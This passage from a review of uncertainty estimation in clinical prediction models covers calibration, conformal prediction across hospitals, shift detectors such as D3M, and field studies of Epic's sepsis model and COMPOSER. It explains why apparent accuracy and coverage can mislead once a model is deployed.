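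Larger differences between patients produced more extreme results. A standard neural network trained on newborns was more confident about practically every adult than about the newborns it was tested on, although it ranked the adults' risk worse than chance (0.440). SNGP also ranked the adults' risk worse than chance (0.459), but it was less confident about practically all of them, as intended. However, it was poorly calibrated on newborns, with an ECE of 0.327, compared with 0.030 for the standard network. When trained on Boston adults, SNGP was usually more confident about the Chinese children than about other adults.

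The move from Boston adults to Chinese children also shows that ECE can improve even when models get worse at distinguishing patients who die from those who survive. Averaged over the seven algorithms, the AUROC for predicting death fell from 0.71 to 0.50, which is no better than chance, but the ECE improved from 0.20 to 0.16. A hospital that checked only calibration would have thought the models more trustworthy for these children.

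Uncertainty estimates do respond to some shifts in the data. *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026) trained a model on one group of research volunteers and tested it on another. Average model uncertainty rose by 21% to 47%, depending on the measure of disease, while data uncertainty stayed within 10% of its earlier level. Both kinds of uncertainty behaved as they should, but a higher average doesn't show which patients' forecasts are wrong.

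### Calibration in newer models

Recent models of health records can still be very poorly calibrated. *MiGHT-EHR* (Rayas, Wang and Turaga, 2026) describes a network that links patients, hospital visits, diagnoses, procedures and drugs. On MIMIC-IV, the network predicted death with an AUROC of 0.788 but an ECE of 0.461. The researchers trained and tested it on the same database, so the test did not involve a new hospital.

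The likely cause is how they handled rare deaths. Only about 1.6% of test visits ended in death, and during training they discarded survivors until deaths made up half of the examples. A model trained this way learns risks for an imaginary hospital where half the patients die. If balancing is the only problem and $\pi$ is the real death rate, the correction is

$$\text{corrected odds}=\text{predicted odds}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

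With $\pi=0.016$, a predicted risk of 50% becomes 1.6%, and 90% becomes about 13%. The AUROC stays at 0.788. Balancing can't be the only cause of the poor calibration, since Rayas and colleagues also balanced the data for MIMIC-III and got an ECE of only 0.085 there.

A recalibrated model can also become miscalibrated again. In *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) forecast the state of MIMIC-IV patients in six-hour steps and predicted outcomes such as sepsis from the forecasts. They fitted Platt scaling once, on separate patients, and did not update it. Calibration error generally grew as the forecasts extended from one step to ten, or 60 hours. The shift came from the model's accumulating forecast errors, but a hospital that keeps an old recalibration while its patients change runs a similar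 risk.

### Conformal prediction across hospitals

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible outcomes instead of a single answer. These sets should contain the true outcome at a chosen rate, called the coverage, such as 90%. The method works with any model that returns probabilities, including the logistic regressions and decision trees that hospitals already use.

To set up conformal prediction, a hospital needs calibration patients whose outcomes it knows. Each patient's score is one minus the probability the model gave to the true outcome. With $n$ patients and 90% coverage, the threshold $q$ is the score at position $\lceil 0.9(n+1)\rceil$ when the scores are sorted from lowest to highest. For 99 patients, that is the 90th score. A new patient's prediction set contains every outcome whose score would be at most $q$.

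Suppose $q$ is 0.3. A patient with a 10% risk of death gets the set "survival", because survival scores 0.1 and death scores 0.9. A patient with an 80% risk gets the set "death". At 50%, both outcomes score 0.5, so the set is empty. If $q$ were 0.6, the same patient's set would contain both. Returning an empty set or a set with both outcomes is a form of selective prediction, because the model does not predict a single outcome.

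The coverage guarantee holds if new patients come from the same distribution as the calibration patients. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict chronic kidney disease risk, with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage was 80% to 98% on patients from the original dataset but 21% to 25% on a small sample from MIMIC-IV, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing randomly between two outcomes.

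A better-matched transfer was much more successful. In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) predicted death for 106,488 patients at 82 eICU hospitals, using separate hospitals for training, calibration and testing. With XGBoost, the prediction sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of patients at the test hospitals, almost exactly the target. Calibrating on several hospitals, with records in a common format, probably helped.

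But only 16.1% of the patients who died had a set that included death. Because fewer than 11% of all patients died, the method could miss most deaths and still keep overall coverage close to 90%. A clinician who trusted the stated coverage would have been falsely reassured about most of the patients who died.

The share of deaths covered also depended on the scale of the probabilities. When You and colleagues divided every patient's odds of death by four and calibrated again, the share of deaths covered fell to 2.4%, and when they multiplied the odds by four, it rose to 59.3%. Neither change affected the ranking of patients, and overall coverage stayed between 89% and 90%.

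Setting separate thresholds by predicted risk and by outcome raised the coverage of deaths to 90.8%, but the prediction sets then contained both survival and death for 63.7% of patients. The method became safer mainly by giving these inconclusive results, which leave clinicians to assess those patients without its help.

Average coverage can hide failures in some groups. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data* (2026) tested prediction intervals, the equivalent of prediction sets for numerical outcomes, on 61,538 inpatient records from 3,793 US hospitals. The intervals contained the true value 95.0% of the time overall, as intended, but only 81.7% of the time for the fifth of patients with the most uncertain predictions. Adjusting the intervals with a Bayesian estimate of uncertainty raised coverage for this group to 90.9%. Without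 the conformal step, the Bayesian intervals covered less than 16% of true values.

Averaging over hospitals has the same drawback. If coverage is 85% at one hospital and 95% at another of the same size, the average meets a 90% target although neither hospital does. You and colleagues found this kind of cancellation when they calibrated patients separately according to whether staff had recorded a particular measurement. For a small neural network, separate calibration brought coverage in the worse of the two groups 1.2 percentage points closer to the target when they pooled all the hospitals, but only 0.04 points closer on average within individual hospitals.

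### Probes on record models

None of these studies trained a probe to predict whether a patient-record model's answers were correct and then tested it at another hospital. Rayas and colleagues fit probes to their network's activations, but these predicted outcomes and diagnoses rather than whether the network was correct. Their probe for death had an AUROC of 0.747, compared with 0.788 for the network's own output.

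A correctness probe might not add much to a mortality model. If the model predicts survival for everyone, its errors are the deaths, so the probe would be a second mortality model built on the same activations. The final layer has already learned to predict deaths from them. The probe could still help if an earlier layer holds information that doesn't reach the output, or if the probe is trained on labeled cases from the new hospital.

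Researchers could use the eICU records to test directly whether a probe detects a model's errors better than the model's own confidence does. They could train the probe on errors at some hospitals and compare the two methods at others, counting missed deaths and false alerts separately. Testing at other hospitals matters because probes that worked on one set of medical exam questions were nearly useless on another.

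## Observations of clinical prediction systems in use

Researchers can use stored records to find which wrong predictions a confidence score would have flagged, but they have to observe a system in use at a hospital to learn what staff do about them. The best-known example of a system studied this way is Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of US hospitals had installed before outside researchers measured how often it was wrong.

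### The Epic sepsis model

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis prediction model, a logistic regression released in 2018, gave each patient a new score every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared its scores with outcomes for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, most of them in 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays but caught only 843 of the sepsis cases (33%), so about one flagged stay in eight involved sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, staff who reassessed patients at every alert would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis within four hours.

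The model was less likely to flag patients whom staff were slow to treat. Healthcare Innovation also reports that 60% of the patients the model missed got timely antibiotics. Together with the study's other counts, this implies that about 870 patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics in time. The model flagged 183 of them (21%), compared with 39% of those who did get them in time. Obvious cases are probably easier for both staff and software to recognize.

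Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who led the evaluation, attributes the gap between Epic's results and his team's to different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics, so the model could get credit for predicting sepsis that staff already suspected. Singh's team used a definition closer to Medicare's and excluded scores from after clinicians had intervened. Epic disputed the study, and Singh agrees that the company's analysis was not wrong, given its definition.

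Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. The model combines many decision trees, and each hospital tunes it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems.

| Health system | AUROC for sepsis | Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients with sepsis | Alerts per case within 12 hours |
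|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

Version 1, which ran silently, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. The new version is clearly better, but most of its alerts are still false. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate. The 2026 study suggests using team huddles and bedside checks by nurses to tell true alerts from false ones.

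The thresholds also show that a raw score means little outside its own hospital. A score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at the other three hospitals, even though all four had tuned the model locally. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 health care organizations still used version 1.

### A model that can decline to predict

Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores during a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available, because the scores are too variable. This is a simple form of selective prediction, but at Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria in that first hour without a blood count, so they had no usable score beforehand.

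COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, is a neural network that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis in the next four hours from vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and drugs. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues developed it with records of 515,720 patients from two health systems and described it in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (2021). If a patient's data look too unfamiliar, perhaps because of a typing error or missing tests, COMPOSER returns "indeterminate" instead of a risk.

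It makes this decision with conformal prediction, which here tests whether a patient is familiar. Typically, the software scores how strange each patient is and compares that score with those of reference patients. If only 9 of 999 reference patients are at least as strange as the new one, the new patient ranks among the strangest 10 in 1,000, and a system with a 5% cut-off would withhold its prediction. By design, it would also withhold about 5% of predictions for patients just like the reference group. At a hospital with different patients, the share could be far higher. A hospital considering such a system should ask what share of predictions it withholds and how many of those patients turned out to have sepsis.

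Withholding predictions for unfamiliar patients does not prevent false alerts about familiar ones. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, set COMPOSER's threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases. Earlier work had shown that only 20.1% of alerts would be correct at that setting.

A study compared 6,217 patients with sepsis before and after two emergency departments began sending COMPOSER's alerts to nurses. Deaths in hospital from sepsis fell by 17% in relative terms. This is encouraging, and few clinical models have any evidence about deaths. But because the study compared two periods, other changes between them, such as in staffing, other sepsis training or the severity of patients' infections, could explain some or all of the fall. The study also cannot separate the effect of withholding predictions from the effect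 of the alerts, since the departments introduced both together.

A later version of COMPOSER uses a language model to reassess uncertain cases. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a range of COMPOSER scores in which few alerts are correct and a higher score hardly makes a correct alert more likely. For patients in this range, the language model considers 19 possible diagnoses, including sepsis and conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure and alcohol withdrawal. The software acts on the uncertainty itself, so the result doesn't depend on a nurse interpreting a confidence score correctly.

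### Shifts at seven Toronto hospitals

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, studied an early warning system that predicts each day whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. They simulated its use with records of 143,049 patients from the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals, so no clinician acted on its predictions.

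Their shift detector compares the model's outputs for two groups of patients and needs no outcomes. It uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\overline{k(s,s')}+\overline{k(t,t')}-2\,\overline{k(s,t)}$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are outputs for patients from the original group, $t$ and $t'$ are outputs for new patients, $k$ measures how similar two outputs are, and the bars denote averages. As a simple case, suppose $k$ is 1 if two patients are in the same risk band and 0 otherwise, half of the original patients are at low risk and half at high risk, and all the new patients are at high risk. Two original patients are in the same band half the time, two new patients always are, and an original and a new patient are half the time. The result is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the new patients were also evenly split, the result would be 0.

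The detector would give the same 0.5 whether the new patients were sicker or the model had begun to overestimate their risk. Subasri and colleagues therefore used the recorded outcomes to check which shifts had made predictions worse.

Models trained at academic hospitals worked well at community hospitals, but models trained at community hospitals did worse at academic ones. Among patients aged 65 or over, that transfer lowered the AUROC for predicting death by 0.05. At one hospital, changes in the number of BNP tests and D-dimer tests (for blood clots) lowered the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease by 0.12. Two other hospitals upgraded to a more sensitive troponin test, which caused no detectable shift.

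The researchers detected no shift from COVID-19 when they pooled data from the whole pandemic period. A detector run on 14 days of data at a time found one in April 2020, during the first wave. Pooling several months can therefore hide a change that matters for a few weeks.

Retraining the model when the detector raised an alarm worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule or leaving it unchanged. Subasri and colleagues report an average AUROC gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic, but this is probably a misprint. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model's would have been at most 0.56, while the paper gives values of 0.75 to 0.87 for its main groups of diagnoses.

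Retraining the model required recorded outcomes, although the alarm worked without them. The best setup used 60 days of earlier data to allow for the delay in recording outcomes. Training for too long made the model forget what it had learned. Adding records from community hospitals made predictions worse at academic hospitals.

### Confidence during the pandemic

Epifano, Glass and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model*, gave intensive-care clinicians an app that used 12 values, such as age and blood lactate, to predict death. It showed predictions from an ordinary neural network and a Bayesian one, the influence of each value on the prediction, and a confidence score for the Bayesian prediction. A score of 0.9 meant that the Bayesian model was more certain about this patient than about 90% of the patients it was trained on.

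The clinicians used the app in 2021, during a COVID-19 surge, and again in 2023. Busy staff had to type the values into their phones, and the researchers obtained outcomes for only 43 patients. The Bayesian network and the clinicians, who made their predictions before seeing the app's, were each right for 90% of these patients. The ordinary network was right for 84%, or about three fewer patients.

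Confidence was significantly lower than on the training data in 2021, but not in 2023. Epifano and colleagues conclude that the score may detect shifts even in small groups. However, the score was misleading as a warning of errors, because the network was less confident in 2021, when it was right for 95% of patients, than in 2023, when it was right for 83%. The 2021 patients were unusual, but their outcomes may have been easy to predict, since about 80% of them died.

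The study had 43 patients and about four errors, too few to measure how well confidence separated right from wrong predictions. Confidence tended to be higher for correct predictions, but the researchers showed this only on training data. Clinicians recorded their own predictions before they saw the app's, so the study can't show whether the confidence score or the explanations helped them catch an error.

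### An alarm for harmful shifts

A hospital would prefer an alarm that ignores harmless changes. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method designed to provide one. Like an ensemble, it measures disagreement among many versions of a model that all fit the training data.

D3M gets these versions from a neural network whose last layer is Bayesian. The network's average prediction gives each patient $i$ a predicted outcome $\bar y_i$, and version $k$ gives the outcome $\hat y_i^{(k)}$. In a batch of $m$ patients, D3M finds the version that disagrees most with the average:

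$$\phi=\max_k\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\bigl\{\hat y_i^{(k)}\neq\bar y_i\bigr\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement. Before installation, D3M calculates $\phi$ for many batches of familiar patients that the network did not train on. If $\phi$ is below 12% in 95 out of 100 of these batches, for example, D3M then raises an alarm whenever $\phi$ reaches 12% in a batch of new patients. It needs neither the new patients' outcomes nor the original training records, which a vendor may be unable to share for privacy reasons.

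If the patients haven't changed, this rule gives false alarms about 5% of the time. For harmless shifts, Nguyen and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate of an idealized version is at most

$$\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,O\!\left(e^{-n\epsilon_0^2+d}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the chosen rate, $n$ is the number of training patients, $\epsilon_0$ is a safety margin for the model's error rate and $d$ measures how complex the model can be. With $d=50$ and $\epsilon_0=0.05$, the exponential is 1 for 20,000 patients, which makes the guarantee useless, but only about 0.000004 for 25,000. A large neural network can have a $d$ far greater than its number of training patients, so the guarantee is mainly useful for simpler models.

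The proof also assumes no concept shift, so it doesn't cover cases like the hypothetical Hospital B and its patients with asthma. The idealized method can miss a harmful shift, no matter how many patients it is tested on, if the versions already disagreed as much about familiar patients as they do about the new ones.

The practical method, D3M, samples versions of the model instead of searching through all of them. The researchers tested it on stored hospital records. They trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. Its performance hardly changed in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, its performance dropped, and D3M and the other methods they tried all detected the shift.

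Detection was less reliable with small batches. On a heart-disease dataset from several hospitals, where the shift was known to be harmful, D3M detected it in 69% of tests with batches of 50 patients. The rate varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. One competing method detected the shift 98% of the time, although it did much worse than D3M on microscope images of lymph nodes.

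### A hospital-wide alarm and a warning about one patient

D3M gives one answer for a whole batch. Suppose a model's error rate rises from 10% to 15% at a new hospital, and D3M correctly raises an alarm about a batch of 1,000 patients. The predictions for 850 patients are still right. A nurse who distrusted all 1,000 equally would be no better at finding the 150 wrong ones than before the alarm. D3M raises no alarm at the old hospital, where 100 predictions in every 1,000 are wrong.

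This kind of alarm helps the people who decide whether to retrain the model or switch it off. Nguyen and colleagues suggest sending it to a hospital's data managers or the committee that oversees its models. The disagreement among D3M's versions could also serve as a score for each patient, but the researchers tested it only as an alarm for batches.

COMPOSER's "indeterminate" result applies to an individual patient, but it indicates only that the patient is unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity does not always lead to error, since the network in the pandemic study predicted unfamiliar patients' outcomes well.

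### Why live results are hard to interpret

A prediction can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 40% risk of death for each of 100 patients, and its alerts lead to treatment that halves the risk. Twenty patients die instead of 40, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk. Its 80 apparent false alarms include 20 patients whose lives the treatment saved. If the hospital recalibrates the model on these outcomes, it will predict a 20% risk for similar patients. Staff may then stop treating them, which would return the death rate to 40%.

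Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call such treatments confounding medical interventions. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, warn that using a model successfully can invalidate its predictions. As a remedy, *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends predicting what would happen to a patient under a specified treatment. This works best with data from randomized trials, which are scarce.

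Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. In the 2026 study of Epic's model, a patient counted as having a suspected infection only if staff had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics, so an alert that prompts both can help create the sepsis case it predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels at all four health systems. The comparison between versions may still favor version 2, because staff saw its alerts but not version 1's.

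The same effect could distort a before-and-after study of deaths. Suppose 1,000 patients meet the definition of sepsis before a hospital introduces a model, and 110 of them die. Afterwards, the hospital has the same number of these patients and deaths, but alerts also lead staff to test and treat another 200 patients with mild illness. These patients now meet the definition too, and two of them die. The death rate falls from 11% to 9.3%, a relative drop of 15%, even though the model has prevented no deaths.

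Outcome data also arrive late or not at all. The Toronto records did not include deaths after discharge, and the pandemic study had no recorded outcome for about half of its 84 patients. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest tracking an earlier outcome, such as 5-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. A drop in accuracy would then show up weeks sooner, although a model could still predict early deaths well while getting worse at predicting later ones.

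Errors that clinicians catch are the hardest to count. If a nurse sees a low confidence score, doubts a sepsis alert and takes no action, the record may show only that she did not act on the alert. It would look the same if she had ignored the alert because she was busy. To tell these cases apart, a hospital would have to record what she thought before the alert, what the screen showed her, what she did next and whether the patient had sepsis. It would also need a comparison group of nurses who saw the same alerts without the confidence score.
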